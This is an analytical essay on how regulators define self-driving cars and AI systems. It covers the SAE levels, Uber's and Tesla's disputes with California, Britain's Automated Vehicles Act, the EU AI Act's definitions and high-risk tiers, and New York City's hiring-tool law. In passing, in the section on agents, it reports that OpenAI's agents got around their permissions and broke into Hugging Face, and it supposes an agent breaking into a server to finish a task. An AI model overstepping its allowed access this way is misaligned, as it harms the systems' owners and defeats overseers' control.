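A level does not show how well a car drives. Under the standard, each party's role follows from the design of the system and "not necessarily" from what that party does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". By the same logic, a car's level stays the same whether it keeps hitting kerbs or completes a thousand trips without a mistake. According to the standard, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

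The level applies to the driving feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a city street and Level 4 in a car park. This makes the levels awkward to use in a law that licenses vehicles.

J3016 is therefore a function-based definition that depends on the maker's intention. (The "intended purpose" rule in EU law relies on a similar idea.) Unlike a definition based on achieving goals, J3016 includes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because its makers meant it to drive itself. This helps regulators, who can apply the definition from the first day of testing, before the car has a safety record. The disadvantage is that the company being regulated holds most of the evidence about intention.

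### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

California's 2012 statute defined autonomous vehicles by capability. The technology had to be able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Anyone who wanted to test such a vehicle on public roads needed a permit.

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit, and with an employee behind the wheel of each car. On December 14 the DMV's chief counsel wrote to the company that this was illegal, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. Anthony Levandowski, Uber's head of self-driving cars, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars still needed a person to monitor them at all times, so they did not have the capability described in the statute. He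 compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, thousands of which were driving around the Bay Area without permits, and said that Uber had asked the DMV what the difference was and received no answer.

Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016), by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, called Uber's argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Read literally, the statute supported Uber, because it defined the technology by an ability that companies run tests to develop. Its testing provisions even required a human monitor in a vehicle that, by definition, did not need one. But on Uber's reading, the permit rules would not have applied to any test vehicle in the state. Smith had pointed out this flaw when Nevada drafted its rules, and again when California copied them.

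Smith still thought the DMV was right. California tells judges to read its penal code "with a view to effect its objects and to promote justice", and if they read the vehicle code the same way, a strictly textual argument would be weak. But a court that read the statute as closely as the US Supreme Court read the machinegun law in *Garland v. Cargill* might well have agreed with Uber.

On December 16, two lawyers in the state attorney general's office told Uber to take the cars off the road or face an injunction, and noted that 20 other companies had obtained permits (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*). The DMV then withdrew the cars' registrations because the paperwork did not identify them as test vehicles. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had fewer rules, but in March 2017 it applied for the $150 California permit after all and received it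 (Fortune, 2017). The state won because it controlled vehicle registration, and no court settled the argument about the definition.

A year later, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The employee who was supposed to monitor it had been looking at a phone. Uber had argued as if the need for a monitor were a fact about the technology, but whether anyone is monitoring can change from one second to the next.

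The DMV rewrote its regulations to close the gap. California DMV (2018) deleted the phrase about having the capability to drive without physical control or monitoring. The resulting text, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), refers to SAE Levels 3 to 5 instead and specifies that an employee who monitors the car "shall not affect" whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The 2026 rules go further. They cover a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, so a prototype that cannot yet drive alone is covered because of what its makers want it to become. (The same definition still contains a sentence about being capable of operating without monitoring, which a determined lawyer could try to use.)

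The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, solved the problem in a similar way. Its crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the maker intends it to work as one "in its mature form", whether or not a safety operator is present. J3016 now also classifies a test vehicle by its intended production design.

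### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Uber's argument failed for a prototype with a paid monitor, but it has worked for Tesla, which sells cars to the public and relies on customers to monitor them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and highways, but the company classes it as Level 2 because the driver must supervise it. Some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). They are still legally responsible for the car throughout those trips.

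The classification matters most for permits. Tesla's customers can use the software in California without any autonomous vehicle permit. Since July 2025, Tesla has run a "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area in which human drivers use the software as driver assistance. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* reported in early 2026 that the company had only the entry-level permit, which allows testing with a person in the driver's seat, and had not applied for any other. According to CBT News, Tesla had reported only 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, and none since 2019. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, needed further permits because it wanted to remove the driver.

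Tesla cannot argue that its Cybercab is Level 2, because the two-seat car has no steering wheel or pedals and nobody inside can take over. The Cybercab carries passengers in some US cities, and Tesla began selling it to selected customers in November 2026 (*Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, Digital Journal, 2026). In late 2026, the software in ordinary customers' cars is still Level 2. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to offer these customers unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but only if they add their cars to its robotaxi fleet, which operates within mapped zones.

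#### Crash reports

The classification matters less for crash reports, because NHTSA's order covers both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. For either kind, a company must report a crash within five days if the system was on and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Only companies with automated driving systems must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed and, in monthly reports, many crashes that only damaged property.

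One commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the order altogether. NHTSA refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because reports on Level 2 systems had informed numerous investigations. It justified the extra duties for automated systems by saying that they do all the driving without a driver's involvement. The small difference in duties also helps in practice, because a company gains little by labeling its system Level 2. It avoids some paperwork about minor damage but still has to report fatal crashes.

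The order also prevents evasion through late handovers. It counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the crash is still included in the statistics if the system returns control to the driver two seconds before impact.

NHTSA found that companies had misclassified systems in their reports under earlier versions of the order, filing Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. The public also sees less than the agency does, because companies may ask it to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but other details are redacted.

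#### Marketing

California accepted the classification but challenged how Tesla described its cars to customers. From 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Full Self-Driving Capability" and claimed that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against the company in November 2023, and California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the decision on December 16, 2025. The terms were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and "cannot now".

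An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV reduced the penalty and gave the company 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot". Tesla did so and avoided a suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which it still uses in the United States. In Europe, it switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026 after German objections (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

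For years Tesla told regulators that its cars needed a driver while telling customers that they would hardly need one. A definition based on design intent invites this, because a company can describe its intention differently to different people. California's 2026 rules allow the DMV to classify a vehicle using "any relevant information", including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media stories, so the company's own label is only one piece of evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the agency added these examples to make clear what it might rely on.

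These rules could in theory cover Full Self-Driving. Tesla openly intends customers' cars to drive unsupervised, and the rules cover vehicles "designed with the goal of" doing that. Tesla could answer that the feature customers use today requires supervision and that an unsupervised one would be a different feature. The DMV's finding that the cars cannot operate as autonomous vehicles would support that answer. In 2016 Smith distinguished Uber from Tesla partly because Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla did not, and because Tesla's cars were on the road mainly to take their occupants somewhere. The first difference disappeared once Tesla advertised "Full Self-Driving Capability". The second has weakened, since customers' trips also help a company develop its software. Smith had expected software updates to make testing harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

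### The British self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. The Act follows 2022 proposals from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. A vehicle satisfies the test if its makers designed or adapted it intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary, rather than the maker, decides whether a vehicle passes and can then authorise it for use on the road.

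Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if it is "controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The word "immediate" allows a person to sit in the driver's seat and take over after a warning, much as at SAE Level 3. But the car does not meet the definition if it is safe only because that person is ready to grab the wheel at any second.

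This test combines a function, an intention and a capability. A vehicle is considered on the basis of intention, but intention alone is not enough to pass, as it would be under J3016. Ministers must set the safety standard in a statement of principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is hard to measure, but the government only has to measure it once for each type of vehicle, and can ask the company for evidence.

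The legal consequences also differ from California's. In San Francisco, having its cars classed as "autonomous vehicles" meant Uber needed a permit, and it gained no benefit it wanted because its employees were in the cars anyway. In Britain, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while the self-driving feature is on. If a company avoids authorisation, its customers remain liable for how the car drives. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. A company in Tesla's position could still call its product driver assistance, but it could not easily market it as self-driving.

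Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, but authorisation depends on detailed regulations and the statement of safety principles. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward to spring 2026 a permit scheme for small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services, and that it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Nobody knows yet how strictly officials will apply the test, or what they will do with a car that drives safely on most roads but badly on a few.

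### Why driving is easier to define than an agent's work

All these definitions assume that there is one job, which either a person or a machine is doing. People had been driving for more than a century before anyone tried to define self-driving cars, and the DMV can list the parts of the task in a single paragraph. A general-purpose software agent has no single job. The same agent may rewrite a company's code and book flights, and its maker may not have thought of either use. Its designers intended it to do something like "whatever the user asks for", so asking about their intent doesn't help a regulator.

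The setting in which a self-driving vehicle operates is also known. Its maker can describe this setting, called the operational design domain, in terms of roads, speeds and weather, and a regulator can change it. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's DMV imposed the ban in November 2026 after Waymo's cars entered work zones, which the DMV called "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covered only freeways, so the DMV did not have to decide whether Waymo's cars were safe in general.

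The nearest equivalent for an agent is the list of tools, accounts and permissions in its scaffold. Companies can write such a list, and a law could require one. But it is less reliable than a map, because a capable agent may find a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. A robotaxi that strays outside its domain is also easier to notice than an agent that does, because it is still on a road where people can see it.

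The state has much control over vehicles on public roads. They carry number plates, police can stop them, and an agency can withdraw their registration. California beat Uber by withdrawing registrations, without winning the legal argument. AI agents mostly run on private servers. Even OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and outsiders would have found it harder to work out whose they were.

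In much of the world, a car maker must also obtain type approval, which means an authority checks each vehicle model against technical rules before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, lets authorities approve cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane at Level 3. In January 2026, a UN working party in Geneva approved the draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving systems. The United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, but California's permits serve some of the same purpose as type approval. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that these permits are under challenge, as the Teamsters union has sued to have the 2026 rules repealed.

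No authority in the United States or the EU has to approve a general-purpose agent before its release. It would also be hard to decide what the authority should examine, because any business can connect an agent to a new tool or put a different model inside the same scaffold. Cars receive software updates too, but customers cannot usually give them new abilities.

Finally, regulators can count crashes. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death, and says it chose a "broad and objective" definition so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven gives a crash rate that can be compared with that of human drivers.

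Even with self-driving vehicles, regulators took some time to learn what to count. California used to require testers to report every time the autonomous mode switched off. The California DMV dropped that requirement in 2026 because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and now asks about system failures that make a test driver take over. Mistakes by AI agents are harder to count than either. An agent may delete a file that nobody misses for a month, or leak a password that a thief uses a year later. There is also no obvious unit, like miles driven, for measuring how much an agent has been used.

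Without these advantages, the wording doesn't transfer well to AI agents. "Nobody is monitoring" identifies dangerous machines on the road because any unmonitored car can kill someone. In an office, the same words would cover a harmless script that emails overdue invoices. The definition of the dynamic driving task also excludes strategic decisions, yet much of the danger in a long-horizon agent comes from the strategy it chooses when its first attempt fails.

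The approach should work better for agents that have one job. A legislator could define an agent that trades shares, or one that changes the settings of a power grid, by listing the parts of the task and asking whether a person or the software performs them. The government could then test the agent on that job in a known setting. But a company could do the same work with a general-purpose agent never described as a trader or a grid operator, so the definition would have to cover what an agent does as well as what its maker designed it to do.

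## AI laws that define systems by technique, by inference and by use

The EU's AI Act applies to software that does almost any job, from grading exams to controlling lifts, so its drafters could not start from one known task, as regulators of self-driving cars did. Instead, they wrote a broad definition of "AI system" and a list of products and sensitive uses that determines which of those systems carry heavy duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in 2021. Legislators passed it in 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

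### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The 2021 draft had a technology-based definition. It covered software developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The annex contained three groups:

- machine learning, in which a program works out its method from data
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have supplied
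- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

The third group was the most obviously over-inclusive. A program that averages the answers to a survey uses a statistical approach, and an old route planner uses search. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the list would classify almost all existing and future software as AI, including software unrelated to AI. It also pointed out that signal processing, a neighbouring field, had never been regulated so broadly without regard to use.

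The final Act has no such annex. Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition, and the test is now whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible, but no longer mentions statistical approaches.

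The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, adopted in July 2025, divides the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very few systems.

| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Almost nothing, since even quantum and biological computers count |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Only systems that people operate entirely by hand |
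| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that follows only rules people wrote |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Nothing, because these are only examples |
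| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Almost nothing |

#### "Varying levels of autonomy"

This phrase sets a very low threshold for how independent of humans a system must be. Recital 12 requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In the Commission's reading, a system that waits for a person to type something and then produces an answer by itself is independent enough, because nobody specified the exact answer.

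The legal scholar Paul Weitzel shows that a computer needs very little autonomy to meet this requirement. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a computer to fill the screen with a picture of a dog. The computer sets about two million pixels without the user choosing the colour of any of them. Weitzel suggests that legislators require "substantial" autonomy, or name the decision that worries them, such as "autonomy over termination" in an employment law.

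A low threshold has the advantage of being hard to evade. Weitzel notes that under a stricter rule, a developer could have the system issue its decisions as extremely confident recommendations that the average user would rubber-stamp. That would not work under the EU's wording. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that the autonomy element covers the whole range of agents, including those that need a person to confirm every action.

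#### Objectives nobody set

The 2021 draft referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase that also appeared in the OECD's 2019 definition. Weitzel calls the phrase a mistake because a rogue system that pursued its own goals would fall outside the law meant to restrain it. He thinks the final wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", has the same fault, since an implicit objective is normally one that an explicit objective implies.

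The Commission reads "implicit" more broadly. It counts goals that nobody stated but that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour, and accepts that these may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. On this reading, an agent that had picked up an unwanted goal in training would still be an AI system. Its guidelines do not bind courts, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A drafter who wanted to avoid the dispute could copy the wording of the US standards agency NIST, which adapted the OECD's definition but wrote simply "a given set of objectives".

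#### Inference

The definition therefore relies almost entirely on inference to separate AI from other software. According to recital 12, it should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". In practice, this excludes software if programmers wrote every step from input to output. A spam filter trained on emails labelled "spam" and "not spam" is covered, because it derived its method from those examples.

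The Commission applies this test to the whole life of a system, including its development. A company could not easily avoid the test by training a model and then converting it into a fixed table of answers, because the model learned during development.

None of the definition's seven elements concerns planning or task length. The definition mentions objectives and effects on the environment, which resemble two properties in Chan and colleagues' account of agency, but it sets no minimum for either.

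### Simple software and chess programs

The guidelines describe four groups of software that may fall outside the definition even though some of it can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Programs that improve or speed up established optimisation methods. The Commission's examples include a model that speeds up weather simulations and one that allocates bandwidth on a satellite.
- Basic data processing, such as ordinary spreadsheets, database queries and sales dashboards.
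- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that programmers use where an exact solution would take too long.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

When the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, it treated a method's use "in consolidated manner for many years" as a sign of basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the age of a method should be irrelevant. This is a good objection, since neural networks are also decades old. The text adopted in July kept the wording.

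ICCL also objects to how the guidelines treat logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The guidelines exclude it from the definition when engineers use it for optimisation, but ICCL argues that the definition must cover it when a government office uses it to decide who qualifies for benefits. If ICCL is right, whether the same equation meets the definition's inference requirement depends partly on what it is used for.

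A system also falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could match its performance. Read literally, this would exclude a neural network so badly trained that it did no better than guessing the average. Such a system could do harm if an employer or a bank relied on it.

The Act may also cover too little. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) reads the final text as leaving out traditional rule-based systems written by people, "even if they are complex and their deployment is associated with high risks". That could exclude a tax authority's fraud program with thousands of handwritten rules that no official fully understands. The paper makes an exception for expert systems that draw elaborate conclusions from a large store of knowledge, and cites a legal scholar who argues that courts should extend the Act to complex rule-based systems because they can be just as opaque.

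The Commission's treatment of chess programs shows how unstable the boundary is. It gives a chess program that uses minimax as an example of classical heuristics, which it does not count as AI. Minimax looks ahead through possible moves and assumes that each player will choose the best one available. The program scores the resulting positions with a formula and, as the Commission points out, needs no "prior learning from data". But minimax is a search method, and a few pages earlier the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that do make a system AI.

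If courts follow the specific example, the definition would exclude a chess engine with a handwritten scoring formula but include AlphaZero, which learned to play through machine learning and beat the previous champion program. The definition would separate the two by how they were built, which has no bearing on how dangerous they are.

### Evidence on breadth

The EU's difficulties are common. Weitzel collected 100 laws, national strategies and international agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, then coded every word of their definitions by hand and grouped the words by theme.

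| Element | Documents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A particular substrate, usually a machine | 48 |
| The word "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Imitating a human attribute | 36 |
| Objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| Specific architectures | 17 |
| No definition at all | 32 |

Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial. A sundial is an "engineered system" because people design it on astronomical principles. It also converts the angle of the sun into a new statement about the time, which is inference in the technical sense. A mercury thermometer and a chart for converting cups to litres meet the same description.

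Of the 100 documents, 68 contain a definition, and autonomy appears in 54 of those, or about four in five. Weitzel does not present the collection as comprehensive. Many of the documents are strategies that impose no duties, so a vague definition in them burdens nobody, and a few are bills. The survey is therefore better evidence of how officials write about AI than of how many simple devices could be regulated as AI.

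Weitzel then applies the EU's definition and concludes that it covers the video game *Minecraft* and the word processor Microsoft Word. This seems hasty for *Minecraft*, because recital 12 excludes the game if programmers wrote all the rules by which it generates its world. Word is a better example, because it uses a statistical model of language to predict the end of a user's sentence.

He also argues that the recital's other test, whether a system "transcends basic data processing", is incoherent. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that only reads, writes and moves along a paper tape, and showed that it could carry out any computation if given the right instructions. The largest language model is therefore basic data processing repeated an enormous number of times. This objection is strong against any test that looks at individual operations, but weaker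 against a test based on who wrote the rules, because a learned rule and a handwritten one have different origins even if the same chip executes both.

#### The VADER score

Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the quality of definitions more systematically in *How VADER is your AI?*, by comparing them with seven premises. (VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation".) The first three premises, drawn from successful privacy laws, are that a definition should not name technologies that will become obsolete, should not favour or harm particular sectors of the market, and should use only unambiguous technical terms. The fourth is that its language should be objective. The last three, which concern scope, are that it should exclude work from other fields, exclude ordinary software, and include every AI technique.

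To check scope, they compiled examples of AI techniques, other computing, and work from fields such as engineering and statistics. A definition poses a "critical risk" if it covers ordinary software or work from other fields, or if it treats the market unevenly. If it violates only the other premises, it needs revision.

They scored seven definitions: two from the OECD, two from the United States, and one each from the EU, Britain and Brazil. None passed. Both OECD versions covered a thermostat and a steam engine's governor, a mechanical device that regulates the engine's speed. In the summary table, they rate five definitions as critical risks and list the EU's and Brazil's as needing revision. In the discussion, however, they rate the EU's definition as a critical risk, as the scoring rules require, because its references to statistics and search covered work outside AI.

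The EU definition they scored was the 2021 draft, so the result does not apply directly to the law in force. The verdict on the OECD's 2023 version is more relevant because Article 3(1) uses almost the same words. The recital and the guidelines now exclude an ordinary thermostat, but someone who reads only Article 3(1) might not realise that.

VADER measures how well a definition matches the academic field of AI, but even a definition that matched perfectly would be a poor guide to danger. A law that covered every AI technique and nothing else would include a harmless chess engine. As a remedy, Bezerra and colleagues propose a list of techniques that only AI systems use. This would bring back the main feature of the 2021 draft, and legislators would have to keep revising the list as researchers invented new methods.

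### High-risk uses and intended purpose

Over-inclusion in Article 3(1) matters less because the Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the "vast majority" of AI systems. Most of the burden comes from the rules for high-risk systems. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must manage risks, keep technical records, test the systems, and design them so that people can oversee them.

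An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as a medical device or a lift, or to be a safety component of such a product. Weitzel complains that the Act's references to other laws make it hard to apply, since a developer who wanted to know every covered product would have to read international conventions on marine equipment.

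Under the second, the system's intended use appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

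This second filter is function-based and depends on the "intended purpose", which means "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The SAE levels for driving automation also depend on what the maker meant the product to do. But the Act specifies where to look for that intention, and according to the law firm Freshfields, the evidence includes the instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Because advertisements count, a company would find it harder to do what Tesla did, describing a product one way to regulators and another way to customers.

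In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026). Under the draft, a provider could not avoid the high-risk tier merely by stating in its terms of service that customers may not use the product for high-risk purposes. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that human involvement would not affect the classification either, because it does not change what the system is for. A hiring system would therefore stay in the high-risk tier even if a person had to approve its decisions.

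Splitting a system into parts would not avoid the rules. The AI governance company Enzai quotes a passage in the draft under which several AI systems that form a larger one count as "a single AI system". The same applies to agents that work together through linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

All this is still untested. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Lighter duties, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since August 2, 2026.

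### How a general-purpose agent fits or escapes

Agents easily meet the EU AI Act's first test, the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that they satisfy every element. The definition's reference to physical or virtual environments fits agents particularly well, since they can send emails, change databases and make payments.

The second filter has almost nothing to do with what makes a system an agent. Whether an agent is high-risk "depends on its application domain, not its architecture", in the paper's words. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk because employment is in Annex III. One that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, even if it runs on the same model with the same scaffold.

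The paper's survey of common agents includes coding agents that write and test software, commit it to a company's codebase and deploy it to a test environment. The paper associates them with transparency duties under the AI Act and, if their code ends up in a digital product, with a separate EU law on product security. It does not class them as high-risk. Yet a coding agent with broad permissions could do far more damage than a program that ranks CVs, and it is much more like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

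The Commission's guidelines distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal and concern the results it works towards, from its intended purpose, which is external and concerns the use its provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the purpose of helping one department with its work. Only the intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, so an agent that would break into a server to finish its task is in the same tier as an agent with the same purpose that would stop and ask.

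This was a reasonable choice for the harms the drafters had in mind. A crude program that rejects job applicants from a particular neighbourhood can violate their rights without planning anything, so a test for agency would miss it. Other parts of the Act may also apply to agents, including the bans on harmful manipulation and the rules for general-purpose models, which depend partly on training compute.

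#### Platforms with no particular purpose

Intended purpose works badly for a platform that customers can use to build any kind of agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes two options for the platform's provider. The provider can exclude high-risk uses through both its contracts and technical restrictions, or design the platform to meet the strictest requirements it could reasonably foresee. If it does neither, a customer's use may give it the duties of a high-risk provider, or at least a duty to assist.

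The Act moves some of this responsibility to customers. Under Article 25, a business that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. If a recruitment agency connects a general-purpose agent to its applicant database and tells it to rank the candidates, the agency takes on the provider's duties. This closes a gap, although the agency may know little about how the agent works, and regulators may not know that the agency has repurposed it.

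A user can also change an agent's purpose with a single sentence. An employee who normally has an agent organise a calendar might ask it to choose five people for redundancy. The provider has not marketed it for that, and the employer may not know. The paper therefore advises providers to list what an agent can do, which systems it connects to and whom it affects before considering its legal category. It also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A coding agent that drifted in the same way would have to meet them only if it had a high-risk purpose.

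### The six systems under the EU rules

The table applies both filters to the six systems introduced earlier, on the assumption that courts accept the Commission's guidelines.

| System | AI system under Article 3(1)? | High-risk? | Should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless it learns from data | No | No |
| Scheduled script that emails overdue invoices | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No if handwritten, yes if it learned to play | No | No |
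| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Only if intended for a listed use | No |
| Coding agent that works for hours with tools and no approvals | Yes | Only if intended for a listed use | Yes |
| The same coding agent in disguise | Yes | Only if intended for a listed use | Yes |

Article 3(1) classifies systems better than its critics suggest. It excludes the invoice script and a simple thermostat because programmers wrote all their rules, but it covers a "smart" thermostat that learns when a household is at home. A coding agent remains an AI system even if an employee clicks "approve" at every step, because it still produces its own outputs, and even if each run is short, because the definition does not depend on run length.

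A definition based on inference doesn't distinguish a coding agent from a chatbot, because both infer and both have objectives and outputs. A law on dangerous agents that used this definition would also cover every chatbot and most spam filters.

The high-risk tier excludes the spam filters and usually the chatbot, but it also excludes the coding agent. The same agent would be high-risk if its provider sold it as a safety component for managing a power grid, because Annex III covers critical infrastructure. An agent that had fewer permissions and ran for fewer hours a day would also be high-risk if its provider sold it for that purpose. A company can therefore keep a capable agent out of the tier simply by selling it for writing software.

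### New York City's hiring law

It is too early to see how companies respond to the EU's high-risk duties, but New York City has enforced a narrower function-based rule since July 2023. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates in advance.

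Software counts as such a tool only if it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and issues a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council specifically excluded spreadsheets and calculators, which avoids the objection a city agency had raised to the earlier task force's definition.

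The words "substantially assist" could have covered any score that a recruiter sees. But the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a much narrower reading in its 2023 rules. A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

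Suppose software scores each applicant, and a recruiter also considers an interview and a reference. The law applies if the score counts for half the decision, but not if all three count equally. The software and any bias in it are the same in both cases. The employer chooses the weights and does not have to tell anyone if it concludes that the law does not cover its tool.

A firm can therefore use human review to avoid the law, by deciding that its recruiters make the real decisions and that the software's score only informs them. That may be true, or the recruiters may approve the software's ranking with barely a glance, as officers reportedly did with the names from Lavender. Only someone with access to the firm's records, and perhaps to its recruiters, could tell the difference.

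#### 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that a job applicant ought to be able to find under the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices about automated tools from 13.

These numbers do not prove mass evasion, though they look like it. Some of the other employers may not use such software. Others may use it but have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that a human makes the decision. Some may be breaking the law. In each case the employer's website has no report, so an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

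The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects members of one group with how often it selects members of the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in American discrimination cases. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain this, because an employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

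#### The state audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. Operators at the city's 311 helpline failed to direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the right place.

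The audit makes it less plausible that the silent employers were all outside the law. But the word "potential" matters, because the auditors couldn't be certain without knowing how each company weighed its software's output. The audit also found weak enforcement, which is a separate problem from a weak definition. A clearer definition would have achieved little while the department waited for complaints, because job applicants can hardly complain about software they haven't been told about.

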